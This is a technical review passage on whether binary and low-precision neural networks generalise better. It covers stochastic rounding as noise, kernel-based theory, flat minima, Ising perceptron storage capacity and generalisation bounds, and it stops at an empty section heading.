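The best results in the table, those for stochastic rounding, come from full-precision networks trained with noise. Courbariaux and colleagues tested these networks with their latent weights, just as users of dropout switch the noise off after training. Only the deterministic row reports networks that used one-bit weights at test time. The stochastic results fit the noise explanation, which does not need the finished network to be binary, but they are weaker evidence about binary networks than the table suggests. The baseline had no regulariser, so the comparison cannot show that rounding adds anything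 to a network that already has one.

In 2016, Courbariaux and colleagues extended the analogy to binary activations. They described their method as a variant of dropout that rounds the weights and activations instead of setting half of the activations to zero. However, their MNIST network with 4,096 units per hidden layer also used ordinary dropout, and it misclassified 0.96% of the test images. A network with 2,048 units per layer, random rounding of the activations during training and no dropout misclassified 1.40%. The comparison is loose because the widths differ, but it doesn't suggest that rounding can replace dropout. On CIFAR-10, random rounding of the activations gave an error of 10.15%, against 11.40% for deterministic rounding, though the two networks also used different optimisers and forms of batch normalisation.

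### Averaging over the random rounding

For several years, no formal theory supported the idea that rounding regularises a network. Zhang, Yin and Wang (2022) supplied one for binary-weight networks with stochastic rounding in *Why Quantization Improves Generalization*. Their network multiplies the input by a layer of fixed, random real weights and then by a layer of binary weights. The results pass through units that output max(0, s) for input s, followed by a layer of real-valued output weights.

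Each binary weight is +1 with probability (θ + 1)/2, where θ is its latent weight, so its average is θ and its variance is 1 − θ². A unit with inputs a₁, …, aₘ and a bias b (a real number added to the sum) therefore receives a random sum s, with

mean μ = θ₁a₁ + … + θₘaₘ + b

variance σ² = (1 − θ₁²)a₁² + … + (1 − θₘ²)aₘ².

When a unit has many inputs, the sum follows a normal distribution closely. The average output of the unit over all possible roundings is then

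g(μ) = σ φ(μ/σ) + μ Φ(μ/σ),

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the area under it to the left of a point.

Suppose a unit has no bias and 100 inputs, each 0.1 or −0.1, and every latent weight is 0.6 or −0.6. The variance is 100 × 0.64 × 0.01 = 0.64, so σ is 0.8. If 55 inputs agree in sign with their latent weights and 45 disagree, the mean is 10 × 0.06 = 0.6. Then μ/σ is 0.75, φ is 0.301 and Φ is 0.773, which gives

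g(0.6) = 0.8 × 0.301 + 0.6 × 0.773 ≈ 0.70.

Without noise, the unit would output 0.6. If only 45 inputs agree, the mean is −0.6 and the average output is 0.10 instead of 0. Noise has little effect far from zero, where a mean of 2.4 gives an average output of 2.4003. Random rounding thus replaces the sharp corner of max(0, s) with a smooth bend, and the slope rises gradually as Φ(μ/σ) instead of jumping from 0 to 1.

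In a very wide layer, σ settles to the same value for every unit and every input if all inputs have length 1. The average output of the binary-weight network is then the output of an ordinary network with the latent weights and activation function g. Zhang and colleagues call this ordinary network a quasi neural network. They prove that the gradient BinaryConnect computes with the rounded weights equals, on average, the gradient of the quasi network. In the limit of infinite width, training with stochastic rounding is therefore noisy gradient descent on a smooth network with real weights.

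The smoothing is strong at the start of training. If the latent weights start out uniformly distributed between −1 and +1, their variance is 1/3 and rounding adds a variance of 2/3, so the noise in a typical sum is about 1.4 times as large as the sum's variation between units. To check the approximation, Zhang and colleagues trained a quasi network with 1,600 hidden units on MNIST and drew 1,000 random roundings for one test image. The outputs followed a normal distribution before and after training, and the formula's averages matched the simulated ones.

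### Why a smooth unit can learn fewer functions

To find out which functions such a network can learn, Zhang and colleagues use the neural tangent kernel. For a network with output f, the kernel compares two inputs x and x′ by multiplying the gradients of the output at each and adding up over all parameters p:

K(x, x′) = Σₚ (∂f(x)/∂p)(∂f(x′)/∂p).

When a training step adjusts the parameters to raise the output at x, the kernel K(x, x′) determines how much the output at x′ changes. In an extremely wide network, each parameter moves so little that K stays nearly constant throughout training. The kernel at the random starting point therefore determines what the network can learn.

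For inputs of length 1, K breaks up into a fixed set of patterns, each with an order k, and patterns of higher order oscillate faster. When the input has two coordinates, the possible inputs form a circle, and the patterns of order k are the sine and cosine waves that complete k cycles around it. Each order has an eigenvalue uₖ. Training shrinks the part of the error that follows a pattern of order k at a rate proportional to uₖ, so the network learns patterns with small eigenvalues slowly.

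For real weights and the activation max(0, s), earlier work had shown that the eigenvalue uₖ falls polynomially, as k⁻ᵈ for d inputs. Zhang and colleagues prove that with stochastically rounded weights it falls exponentially, as C⁻ᵏ times a polynomial in k. In their appendix, C is 2 divided by the variance of the starting latent weights, so C is 6 if those weights are uniformly distributed. With three inputs, going from k = 10 to k = 20 divides the eigenvalue by 8 for real weights and, leaving out the polynomial factor, by about 6¹⁰, or 60 million, for binary weights with C = 6.

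The learnable functions form the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space. A function lies in this space if the sum of aₖ²/uₖ over all k is finite, where aₖ² is the part of the function's total squared size that belongs to order k. For a target on three inputs with aₖ² = k⁻⁵, the terms for real weights scale as k³/k⁵ = 1/k², so the sum is finite. For binary weights, the terms grow roughly as 6ᵏ/k⁵, so the sum is infinite and the function lies outside the space. Every function in the binary-weight space is also in the real-weight space, because 6ᵏ eventually exceeds k³. The binary-weight network can therefore learn only a strict subset of the functions that the real-weight network can learn, and the missing ones have too much high-frequency detail.

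The difference comes from the corner in max(0, s), which takes a long tail of high frequencies to reproduce, while the smooth bend in g takes almost none. Two standard kernels differ in the same way. The Laplace kernel, exp(−c‖x − x′‖), has a corner where the two inputs coincide, and it gives the same learnable functions as a wide network with real weights and max(0, s). The Gaussian kernel, exp(−c²‖x − x′‖²), is smooth there, and with a random scale on its inputs, its eigenvalues fall exponentially, as the binary-weight network's do.

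Smoothing the learned function could reduce overfitting because fitting a wrong label among correctly labelled neighbours usually requires a narrow bump, which consists of high frequencies. Zhang and colleagues point out that the network also loses any real detail at those frequencies.

Although their discussion uses the word "capacity", the mechanism has little to do with how few values the weights can take. The quasi network has real-valued weights, and its set of functions shrinks only because noise has smoothed its activation. A full-precision network that added random noise of size σ to every sum would have the same averaged activation and the same kernel. The theory therefore supports the noise explanation but doesn't show that hidden codes become parsimonious. The smaller set of functions is still very large. A Gaussian kernel can exactly fit any labels on any finite list of distinct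 inputs, although fitting random labels may take a very long time.

### What the experiments found

Zhang and colleagues trained networks on 90 datasets, each with fewer than 5,000 examples, from the UCI repository, a public collection of machine-learning data. The networks had 512 hidden units, and the binary-weight ones used stochastic rounding. The researchers also fitted classifiers with the Laplace and Gaussian kernels. The table gives the averages over the 90 datasets.

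| Classifier | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-precision network | 96.19% | 77.62% | 18.57 points |
| Binary-weight network | 93.55% | 77.83% | 15.72 points |
| Laplace kernel | 93.52% | 81.62% | 11.90 points |
| Gaussian kernel | 91.08% | 81.40% | 9.68 points |

The full-precision network had a wider gap than the binary-weight network on 61 datasets and a narrower one on 24. A paired t-test across datasets gave t = 4.03, a difference very unlikely to arise by chance. Test accuracy did not differ reliably (p = 0.46). The binary-weight network was more accurate on 48 datasets and less accurate on 37.

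The two kernels followed the same pattern. The Laplace kernel had a wider gap than the Gaussian (t = 3.28), and their test accuracies did not differ significantly (p = 0.67). One sentence in the paper states that the Laplace kernel had the smaller gap, but the statistical test and the average accuracies contradict it.

The binary-weight network's gap between training and test accuracy is 2.85 points smaller than the full-precision network's, and 2.64 of those points come from lower training accuracy. The full-precision network's extra fit evidently did not help on new data, as one would expect if the theory is right about high frequencies, but losing that fit did not make the binary-weight network measurably more accurate. Training accuracy alone is a poor guide to accuracy on new data. The Laplace kernel fitted the training examples as well as the binary-weight network did, but was almost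 four points more accurate on new ones.

A second set of experiments used MNIST and FashionMNIST, with 2,048 hidden units, training sets of different sizes and ten runs of each. Binary weights made the gap between training and test performance much smaller on FashionMNIST but made little difference on MNIST. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to networks overfitting less on MNIST because it is an easier task. That is plausible, but the theory does not predict which datasets will show the effect.

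### How far the kernel argument reaches

The proofs apply to networks whose parameters barely move during training. As the layers widen, the total change in the latent weights stays bounded while their total size grows, so the average change per weight shrinks toward zero. In *QGen*, AskariHemmat, Jeddi and colleagues (2024) object that practical networks may not behave in the nearly linear way the analysis requires, and that the supporting experiments use only small, simple tasks.

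A network that trains for long enough can remove much of the rounding noise meant to restrain it. The histograms in *BinaryConnect* show that training pushed many latent weights in its MNIST networks toward −1 and +1, which Courbariaux and colleagues interpreted as the weights becoming deterministic to reduce the training error. A latent weight of 0.95 has a rounding variance of only 0.10, against an average of 0.67 for the uniform starting weights. As the weights approach their limits, σ shrinks and the corner in the activation sharpens again. This doesn't happen in Zhang and colleagues' theory because the weights stay close to where they started.

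The exponential rate also holds only for orders k much larger than the number of inputs d. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and a sphere in 784 dimensions has 307,719 independent patterns of order 2 alone, about five times the number of training images. Differences at orders far above 784 can hardly affect what a network learns from so few examples. In practice, images vary along far fewer than 784 directions, which lowers the threshold, but the theorem still describes very high orders better than the orders that matter most for a real dataset.

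The proofs cover a network with one rounded layer and real-valued activations, and Zhang and colleagues leave binary activations and deeper networks as open questions. Averaging has a similar smoothing effect on a sign unit. If the unit's input sum is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, its mean output is 2Φ(μ/σ) − 1, a smooth S-shaped curve in μ, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. But this result covers only a single unit, and the noise in one binary layer passes through the sign functions of the next.

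### What is left under deterministic rounding

The kernel argument fails at its first step when rounding is deterministic, as it is in most binary networks. The sum s then has only one value for a given input, so σ is zero and g(μ) is max(0, μ), which still has a corner at zero.

Deterministic rounding still produces errors. For latent weights spread uniformly between −1 and +1, the average squared difference between latent and binary weights is 1/3, half that under stochastic rounding. But the error stays the same from step to step until a latent weight crosses zero, and training can adapt to a fixed error because the loss already includes it. Only weights that keep changing sign act like noise. The histograms in *BinaryConnect* show some latent weights under deterministic rounding stuck near zero, apparently alternating between the two values.

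The error rates in *BinaryConnect* loosely fit this account. On CIFAR-10, deterministic rounding cut the test error by 0.74 percentage points and stochastic rounding by 2.37. On SVHN, the reductions were 0.14 and 0.29 points. These gains can't all be attributed to noise, because Courbariaux and colleagues used real weights at test time only for the stochastically trained networks, which gave those networks another advantage.

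Ichikawa, Kashiwamura and Sakata (2025) solved a model in which deterministic rounding creates lasting noise (*High-Dimensional Learning Dynamics of Quantized Models with Straight-Through Estimator*). A linear model with very many weights learns from examples generated by another linear model. Training uses deterministic rounding and the straight-through estimator, and each example appears only once. The coarsest weights in the study take three evenly spaced values.

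In this model, the error on new examples stays on a plateau for a while, drops suddenly and then levels off, at a lower value when the weights have more bits. For small learning rates, rounding the weights adds an error proportional to Δ²p(1 − p), where Δ is the spacing between neighbouring allowed values and p is the distance from the ideal weight to its lower neighbour, as a fraction of Δ. This added error is largest when the ideal weight is halfway between two allowed values and zero when the ideal weight is itself an allowed value.

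That expression is the variance of a weight that takes the upper value a fraction p of the time and the lower value otherwise. With neighbours −1 and +1 and an ideal weight θ, it equals 1 − θ², the same variance as stochastic rounding. Deterministic rounding can therefore produce as much noise as stochastic rounding, because weights flip back and forth. In this linear model, though, the noise only makes predictions on new data worse.

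Ichikawa and colleagues call quantisation an implicit regulariser, but only in the sense that, in some settings, rounding the inputs widens the range of learning rates at which training remains stable. Their model trains on each example only once, so it cannot memorise, and their analysis cannot show whether the flipping protects a network that trains on the same examples hundreds of times.

### Rounding and flat minima

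Since 2024, most work on rounding as a regulariser has studied weights of two to eight bits. The general method, quantisation-aware training, rounds a network's weights, and often its activations, in every forward pass during training. Researchers favour an explanation of the regularising effect based on flat minima. A minimum of the training loss is flat if small changes to the weights barely raise the loss and sharp if they raise it steeply. Many researchers expect flat minima to generalise better, since a solution that tolerates changes to its weights may also tolerate the difference between training data and new data.

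Rounding could favour flat minima even when it is deterministic. Suppose the loss has two minima as a weight w varies. Near the narrow one, the loss is 100(w − 0.5)², which falls to 0 at w = 0.5. Near the broad one, it is 1 + (w − 3.5)², which never falls below 1. At full precision, the narrow minimum has the lower loss. If w must be a whole number, the narrow minimum gives a loss of 25 at 0 and 1, while the broad one gives 1.25 at 3 and 4. *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable* (2025) uses an artificial loss function with a similar shape to argue that quantisation-aware training implicitly favours flat minima.

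AskariHemmat and colleagues make the argument mathematically. They write the rounded weights as w + Δ and treat the rounding error Δ as random, with an average of zero and no dependence on the gradient. To first order, the network's output changes by Δ · ∇f, where ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. For a squared-error loss, the terms linear in Δ average to zero, which leaves

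average loss with rounding ≈ loss without rounding + average of (Δ · ∇f)².

The last term penalises outputs that are sensitive to the weights, so minimising the rounded loss steers training toward flatter regions. If the rounding errors are independent and uniform over a step of width δ, the term equals δ²/12 times the average squared length of ∇f. Using fewer bits widens the steps and so strengthens the penalty.

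The approximation assumes that the rounding error Δ is small, but with one-bit weights it can be as large as the weight itself. With deterministic rounding, Δ is also a fixed function of the weights, so the assumption that it behaves like independent noise may not hold during training.

To test the theory, AskariHemmat and colleagues trained 243 versions of an image classifier at each of four precisions, on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The versions differed in depth, width, optimiser, learning rate and weight decay. The table gives their average accuracies.

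| Precision | CIFAR-10, training | CIFAR-10, test | CIFAR-100, training | CIFAR-100, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 97.61% | 88.05% | 95.28% | 63.48% |
| 8 bits | 97.50% | 88.01% | 95.17% | 63.44% |
| 4 bits | 96.90% | 87.70% | 93.50% | 63.19% |
| 2 bits | 93.40% | 86.11% | 81.21% | 62.11% |

Going from full precision to two bits narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 32 points to 19. AskariHemmat and colleagues describe the low-bit networks as generalising better, but test accuracy fell at every step down in precision on both datasets. The best evidence for a benefit is the test loss on CIFAR-100, which fell from 1.687 to 1.537 at two bits, so those networks were less often confidently wrong. On CIFAR-10 the test loss rose. In three further comparisons on ImageNet, the two-bit networks all had lower test accuracy than their full-precision counterparts,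 but some 8-bit and 4-bit networks were more accurate on both training and test images. Since a regulariser normally lowers training accuracy, something other than reduced overfitting probably contributed to those gains.

AskariHemmat and colleagues found flatter minima in low-bit networks with one measure of flatness but not with another. For a 50-layer network on ImageNet, the two-bit version's minimum was about 31 times as sharp as the full-precision version's by one standard measure, but about a fifth flatter when the measure accounted for the size of the weights. The adjustment is reasonable because the full-precision weights were larger overall, and a change of a given size matters less to large weights. AskariHemmat and colleagues suspect that earlier researchers who found sharper minima in low-precision networks had not made this adjustment. Still, a result that reverses with the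 choice of measure is weak support for the claim that rounding finds flat minima.

Other researchers start from the opposite premise. *Learning from Loss Landscape* (2025) assumes that quantisation noise sharpens minima and tries to counteract it. *Fisher-aware Quantization for DETR Detectors with Critical-category Objectives* (2024) reports that object detectors overfit during quantisation-aware training and links the problem to sharp minima. In *Bilateral Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Flatter Minima* (2024), 4-bit classifiers on CIFAR-10 did better with an optimiser that explicitly searched for flat minima than with ordinary gradient descent, and an 18-layer classifier exceeded its full-precision accuracy. If rounding alone led training to flat minima, such an optimiser should help less. AskariHemmat and colleagues reply that the improvement doesn't prove low-precision minima were sharper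 to begin with, since an explicit search could make flat minima even flatter.

The disagreement is clearest in tests on unfamiliar kinds of data, such as sketches for a network trained on photographs and paintings. Javed, Le and Salzmann (2025), in *QT-DoG*, argue that noise from rounding the weights leads to flatter minima and improves accuracy on such data. Jiang, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Quantization Meets OOD*, found lower accuracy and a sharper loss around the low-precision solutions. On PACS, a benchmark of images in four styles, quantisation-aware training at 4 bits reduced accuracy on unseen styles from 85.3% at full precision to 57.4%. On the larger DomainNet benchmark, accuracy fell only from 41.0% to 39.1%.

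Jiang and colleagues attribute an earlier positive result, apparently that of Javed and colleagues, to data leakage. The earlier study started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, a practice critics had already faulted for giving networks prior knowledge of the supposedly unseen data. When Jiang and colleagues switched to a network pretrained that way, 4-bit accuracy on the art images in PACS rose from 51.1% to 76.5%, close to the earlier result. This objection is strong, but it doesn't account for every difference. Javed and colleagues rounded only the weights, while Jiang and colleagues also rounded the activations. Their 4-bit networks on PACS also lost 16 points on familiar styles, which looks more like general damage than a failure specific to new data. When they added an explicit search for flatness, their 8-bit networks slightly outperformed full precision on DomainNet, with 41.3%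 on unseen styles.

Researchers still use regularisation to explain isolated results. *Encoding Invisible Causation for Bridge Diagnostic Agents* (2026) compared two ways of fine-tuning a language model to diagnose faults in bridges. The one that stores the model's weights in 4 bits was 2.57% more accurate on balanced data and 1.16% less accurate on data dominated by one type of fault. The paper hypothesises that 4-bit weights force the model to learn coarser patterns, much as dropout does. But in this kind of fine-tuning the 4-bit weights never change, and training adjusts only a small set of added weights at higher precision. Rounding the frozen weights may help by disturbing the model, but it doesn't limit the precision of the weights being trained.

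Flatness needs a different definition for one-bit weights. Under deterministic rounding, a small change in a latent weight does not affect the loss unless the weight crosses zero, so every solution is flat with respect to small changes. A useful measure would have to capture how much the loss rises when some fraction of the signs flip, and each flip moves a weight across its entire range. The approximation in *QGen* does not cover changes that large, and the lowest precision in its experiments is two bits.

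## Whether binary networks can memorise noise, and what that costs

Raj and colleagues hold that binary networks lack the capacity to store individual examples. The noise explanation requires only that rounding makes this harder. Researchers who think binary networks mostly underfit expect large enough ones to memorise like any other network. Random labels are a good test of these views because a network can fit them only by storing them. Mathematicians understand a single unit best, and now know exactly how much it can store.

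### How many random labels one unit can store

A unit with n weights and a threshold of zero is given N random input patterns, each with a random label of +1 or −1. The unit's storage capacity is the largest ratio N/n at which some setting of the weights still gets every label right. For real weights it is 2. Thomas Cover published a formula in 1965 for the number of labellings that a real-weight unit can produce. At N = 2n, that number is exactly half of all 2ᴺ labellings. In a large unit, nearly every labelling is possible when N is slightly below 2n, and almost none is possible when N is slightly above it.

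A perceptron with n binary weights can typically memorise random labels for up to about 0.833 patterns per weight. Averaging gives a higher estimate of one pattern per weight. Each of the 2ⁿ weight settings fits N random labels with probability 2⁻ᴺ, so on average 2ⁿ⁻ᴺ settings fit, and this falls below one when N exceeds n. With 1,000 weights and 900 patterns, the average number of fitting settings is 2¹⁰⁰, yet a typical set of patterns has none, because rare sets with enormous numbers of fitting settings dominate the average. Huang (2024), in *Capacity threshold for the Ising perceptron*, traces the discrepancy to the way the fitting settings cluster around a centre that depends on the patterns.

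Krauth and Mézard predicted the figure of 0.833 in 1989 with the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that does not amount to a proof. In their theory, the typical number of fitting settings is eⁿˢ, with

S = E ln(2 cosh(√Γ Z)) + (N/n) × E ln Φ(Z√(q/(1 − q))) − Γ(1 − q)/2.

Z is a random number from the standard normal distribution, E is the average over Z, and Φ(x) is the area under the bell curve to the left of x. The number q measures how far two fitting settings agree, from 0 for unrelated settings to 1 for identical ones, and Γ measures how strongly the patterns push each weight towards one sign. q and Γ must satisfy q = E tanh²(√Γ Z) and a matching equation for Γ. If both were zero, S would be (1 − N/n) ln 2, the simple average again. With the correct values, S reaches zero at N/n ≈ 0.833.

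The predicted capacity took 37 years to prove. In *Capacity lower bound for the Ising perceptron* (2018), Ding and Sun proved that the capacity is at least the predicted value, provided that a certain function of one variable has its maximum at zero. Huang proved the matching upper bound, provided that a function of two variables never rises above zero. *The storage capacity of the Ising perceptron* (2026) completed the proof in July 2026 by verifying both conditions with computer assistance. The capacity lies between 0.833078599 and 0.833078600, both for normally distributed patterns and for patterns of random signs. *Uniqueness of Replica-symmetric Saddle Point for Ising Perceptron* (2025) had already proved one step without a computer, showing that the equations for q and Γ have only one solution. In *The Constructive Cavity Method for the Ising Perceptron* (2026), Franchini, Concetti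 and Bardella reached the formula by a different method. They also showed that their general version agrees with one OpenAI had published for softer forms of the problem, in which a badly stored pattern makes a setting count for less instead of ruling it out.

A binary-weight unit with 1,000 inputs can store about 833 random labels and a real-weight unit about 2,000, although the two have nearly the same VC dimension. For the same total number of bits, however, binary weights can memorise more than six times as many labels. A 16-bit weight stores at most two labels, or 0.125 per bit, while a binary weight stores 0.833 in its single bit. The lower capacity per weight reduces memorisation only if the designer doesn't use the saved bits to widen the network, and designers of binary networks usually do widen it.

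Training may not reach the 0.833 limit, so the unit's effective capacity can be lower. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) notes that typical solutions are isolated no matter how many patterns the unit has to fit, so changing a few weights rarely leads from one solution to another. A training method that moves in small steps may therefore stop well short of the limit.

### Learning a rule that is itself binary

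One-bit weights clearly help in one case, when the labels are not random but come from another binary-weight unit with the same inputs. Physicists call the unit that supplies the labels the teacher and the one that learns from them the student. Beyond about 1.245 training examples per weight, the teacher's weights are typically the only binary weights that fit every example, so a student that fits its training data also makes no errors on new data.

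The counting argument behind this result shows why the number is finite. If a candidate differs from the teacher in a share f of its weights, the cosine of the angle between them is 1 − 2f, and they disagree on a share ε = arccos(1 − 2f)/π of random inputs. There are about 2^(nH(f)) such candidates, where H(f) = −f log₂ f − (1 − f) log₂(1 − f) is the binary entropy, and each agrees with the teacher on all N examples with probability (1 − ε)ᴺ. The expected number that do so is below one if N/n exceeds H(f)/log₂(1/(1 − ε)).

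| Share of weights that differ | Share of inputs where the candidate is wrong | Examples per weight that rule out all such candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
| 30% | 36.9% | 1.33 |
| 15% | 25.3% | 1.45 |
| 5% | 14.4% | 1.28 |
| 1% | 6.4% | 0.85 |
| 0.1% | 2.0% | 0.39 |

The students that are hardest to rule out differ from the teacher in about 15% of their weights, and 1.45 examples per weight are enough to exclude them. The exact threshold is lower, at 1.245, because rare sets of examples again inflate the average. Students closer to the teacher are ruled out early because there are few of them and each is wrong surprisingly often. In a unit with 1,000 weights, flipping one weight changes the answer on 2% of inputs. There are only 1,000 students with one wrong weight, and each has a probability of about one in 10¹¹ of matching the teacher on all 1,245 examples.

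A student with real weights can always tilt its boundary by an angle too small to change how it classifies any of its examples, so it approaches the teacher without reaching it. The binary student's error falls suddenly, which *Phase Transitions of Neural Networks* compares to a first-order phase transition, such as the freezing of water. *Statistical mechanics of continual learning* (2022) puts the jump to perfect generalisation at the same 1.245 examples per weight.

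*Training a perceptron in a discrete weight space* extends the comparison to weights with more than two values. In its simulations, the student trains continuous weights, similar to latent weights, and rounds them to the values the teacher's weights can take. This student learns the teacher perfectly after a finite number of examples, whereas a student with continuous weights always keeps some error. It needs more examples as the number of allowed values grows, and infinitely many in the limit of continuous weights. The advantage therefore depends on knowing the teacher's possible weights in advance.

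### Learning a rule that is not binary

Most real rules are unlikely to have the form of a single binary-weight unit. Suppose the teacher has normally distributed real weights. The closest binary student has weights with the same signs, but the 37-degree angle between the two weight vectors makes it wrong on about one random input in five, however many examples it sees. The limit that stops the binary student from storing noise also stops it from learning the rule more accurately than this. A real-weight student can keep reducing its error, so it overtakes the binary student once it has enough examples.

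The student can also fail because it receives only some of the inputs that determine the label, which is the case *Unrealizable Learning in Binary Feedforward Neural Networks* studies. The missing inputs act as noise to the student. If a binary student receives a share γ of a binary teacher's inputs and copies the corresponding weights, its weighted sum has a correlation of √γ with the teacher's. The student is then wrong on a share arccos(√γ)/π of new inputs, which is 25% when it receives half the teacher's inputs and 10% when it receives nine tenths of them.

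When the labels don't follow a rule that a binary unit can represent, no such unit fits all the examples once there are enough of them. The gap between training and test error then shrinks because the unit underfits, whereas with labels from a binary rule it shrinks because the unit has learned the rule exactly.

### What counting guarantees for a whole network

For a multilayer network, the oldest guarantee comes from the number of functions it can compute. Consider a function that is wrong on more than a share ε of new inputs. It fits N independent training examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ᴺ, which is less than e^(−εN). If the network can compute M different functions, the probability that any bad function among them fits the examples is at most M e^(−εN). Setting this to a small number δ and solving for ε gives

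test error ≤ (ln M + ln(1/δ))/N

for every function that fits all the training examples, with probability at least 1 − δ.

W binary weights have 2^W settings, so ln M is at most about 0.693W, ignoring the thresholds. The binary network that Raj and colleagues trained on MNIST has about 824,000 weights. With 60,000 examples, the bound on its test error is 571,000/60,000, or about 9.5, which guarantees nothing because an error rate cannot exceed 1. Guaranteeing an error below 10% would take about 5.7 million examples, or a network with at most about 8,700 weights trained on the same 60,000.

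One-bit weights do improve this bound, since the same network with 16-bit weights has a limit of 152, sixteen times as high. But a binary network four times as wide has as many bits as the 16-bit network and loses the advantage, and neither limit is useful when the training set is this small. The bound is weak because it covers every function the network could compute and does not account for a training method that tends to find simple ones.

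### A bound that follows training

PAC-Bayes bounds, named after the theory of "probably approximately correct" learning, replace the number of functions with a measure of how far training has moved from a starting guess. Before seeing the data, the researcher chooses a probability distribution over networks, called the prior. Training ends with another distribution, the posterior. The bound depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, KL, which is small if the posterior remains close to the prior. With probability at least 1 − δ,

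kl(training error, test error) ≤ (KL + ln(2√N/δ))/N,

where both errors are averages over the posterior, and kl(a, b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)) measures how far apart two error rates are. If the prior gives M functions equal probability and the posterior is a single function, KL is ln M, and the bound depends on the same quantity as simple counting.

*Dichotomize and Generalize* (Letarte, Guedj and colleagues, 2019) applied this idea to networks with sign activations and real weights. Its prior and posterior are both normal distributions over the weights. For a network with one hidden layer, the KL divergence between them is half the squared distance between their centres, so adding weights increases it only if the centres differ in those weights.

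Their method predicts with the average output of the cloud. Because the weights are random, each hidden unit outputs +1 with a probability that rises smoothly with its weighted sum. Three hidden units, for instance, have eight possible codes, and the method averages the outputs for those codes, weighted by their probabilities. This average has a usable slope even though the sign function does not, so Letarte and colleagues could train the network by reducing the bound directly. For wider layers, they sample codes at random instead of summing over all of them.

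Suppose a network has an average training error of 2% on 60,000 examples and its weights have moved far enough for KL to be 3,000. The right-hand side of the bound is then about 0.05, which limits the average test error to about 10%. If the network's prediction is the sign of the averaged output, Letarte and colleagues' conversion doubles the limit to about 20%.

They obtained meaningful bounds on real datasets, with accuracy competitive with tanh networks, assuming only that the examples were drawn independently from one source. But the guarantee covers the averaged predictor, not a single network with hard thresholds, and the weights have full precision. Their result shows that binary activations don't prevent useful bounds, but gives no evidence that one-bit weights tighten them. The averaging also smooths a sign unit, as random rounding does, which fits the noise explanation better than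 the scarce-capacity one.

### Most networks that fit may be simple

A large network may be able to memorise but rarely do so, because few of its possible weight settings result in memorisation. Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, proved a version of this for networks whose weights take a limited set of values.

They analysed a procedure, impractical for large networks, that draws random weight settings and keeps the first one that fits every training example. Suppose a small teacher network generated the labels, and a random draw computes the same function as the teacher with probability p. The procedure then needs at most about 1/p draws, so in effect it chooses from a list of 1/p functions fixed in advance. The counting argument applies to that list, and the number of examples needed for an error below ε is about ln(1/p)/ε instead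 of ln M/ε.

The probability p is much larger than the total number of settings suggests, because most weights in a wide network don't matter once a few others are zero. Suppose a network has 784 inputs, 1,000 hidden units and one output, with every weight, bias and scale factor equal to −1, 0 or +1, and the teacher has only 10 hidden units. A random draw matches the teacher if 10 of its hidden units have the right 786 values each, the other 990 each have a scale and a bias of zero, whatever their incoming weights are, and the output unit has the right 12 values. That is 7,860 + 1,980 + 12 = 9,852 requirements, each met with probability 1/3.

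With p at least 3^(−9852), about 108,000 examples guarantee an error below 10%. A bound based on all 787,002 parameters would require about 8.6 million. With 200,000 examples, on all but extremely unlikely training sets, fewer than one in 10⁶⁰⁰ of the networks that fit the data has an error above 10%. The network can still represent nearly all the functions that memorise the data without learning the rule, but a random draw from the networks that fit almost never produces one.

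The number of examples needed grows with the teacher's parameter count multiplied by the bits per parameter, so one-bit or ternary weights reduce it only in proportion to their bit length. For a teacher of the same shape, 16-bit weights would need about ten times as many examples as ternary ones. A full-precision teacher might have fewer units, however, which would cancel some of the difference. The theorem also requires zero to be an allowed value, so it does not cover weights restricted to −1 and +1.

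This result concerns randomly drawn networks, not networks trained with gradients. Buzaglo and colleagues cite small experiments from 2023 in which random networks that fit the data did about as well on new examples as networks trained in the usual way. In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong introducing a set of papers, Vaintrob describes a similar pattern for a wider range of networks, in which several natural ways of drawing random weights make functions that small circuits can compute the most likely, even if the network is far larger than necessary.

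### Storing the wrong labels

Buzaglo and colleagues assumed that every label was correct. Harel, Hoza and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets*, studied binary networks that fit every label when some of the labels are wrong.

Before their result, it was easy to show that a large binary network can memorise any labels. If the inputs are distinct strings of signs, the lookup layer of Yayla and colleagues needs only one hidden unit for each training example labelled +1, and an output unit that returns +1 if any hidden unit does. But for 60,000 images of 784 binary pixels, half of them labelled +1, the network needs about 23.5 million weights to store 60,000 bits of labels.

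Harel and colleagues found a network that needs barely more weights than there are bits to store. In their model, inputs are strings of 0s and 1s, and weights are 0 or 1. Each unit multiplies the weighted sum of its inputs by a scale of −1, 0 or 1, adds a whole-number bias, and outputs 1 if the result is above zero and 0 otherwise. A unit can therefore ignore some inputs, which it could not do with weights of −1 and +1, but it must give all the others the same sign. A teacher network with the same kind of weights labels the examples, and each label then flips with probability e.

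To fit the N noisy labels, a network can compute the teacher's answer and reverse it on the flipped examples. If a share e of the labels are flipped, recording which ones takes at least about N × H(e) bits, where H is the binary entropy. For e = 0.1, H(e) is 0.469, so for 60,000 examples, that is about 28,000 bits.

The construction stores the list indirectly, as the number of a table that matches it. Each table has an entry for every possible input, and each entry is 1 at random with probability e. Such a table matches the flips on all N training examples with a probability of about 2^(−N×H(e)), so among roughly 2^(N×H(e)) tables, at least one should match. Its number takes only N × H(e) bits to write down. The network would have to store truly random tables in full, so Harel and colleagues used a pseudorandom generator, which produces a table from a short string of bits. They showed that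 a binary network with 14 layers can compute any single entry of the table using N × H(e) weights plus smaller terms.

Two more layers output 1 if either the table entry or the teacher's answer is 1, but not both. This reverses the teacher's answer on the flipped examples and leaves it unchanged elsewhere. The network has at least 16 layers, and its weight count is, to leading order, the teacher's plus N × H(e). The deep full-precision constructions described earlier use far fewer weights, but Harel and colleagues note that the total number of bits in those constructions grows faster than N.

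### The price on new data

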